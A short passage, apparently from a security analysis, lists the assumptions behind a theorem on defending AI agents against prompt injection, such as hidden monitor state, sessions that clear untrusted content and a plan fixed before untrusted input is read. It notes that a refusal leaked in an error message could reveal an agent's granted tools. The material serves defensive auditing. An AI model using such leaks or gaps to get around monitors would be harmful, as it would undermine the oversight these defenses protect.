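- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the effects of the agent's internal steps.
- A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content.
- The attacker can't write to the sources that the plan treats as trusted.

The auditor can test several of these directly. For example, if a refusal appears in an error message sent to the supplier, an attacker may learn from it which tools the clerk has granted.

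The theorem's first assumption excludes many current agents. It requires an agent to fix its plan before reading anything untrusted, as CaMeL does, so the theorem doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call. In the office agent's ordinary loop, the model does choose every call, so the office would have to rebuild the loop around a fixed plan before the theorem could apply.
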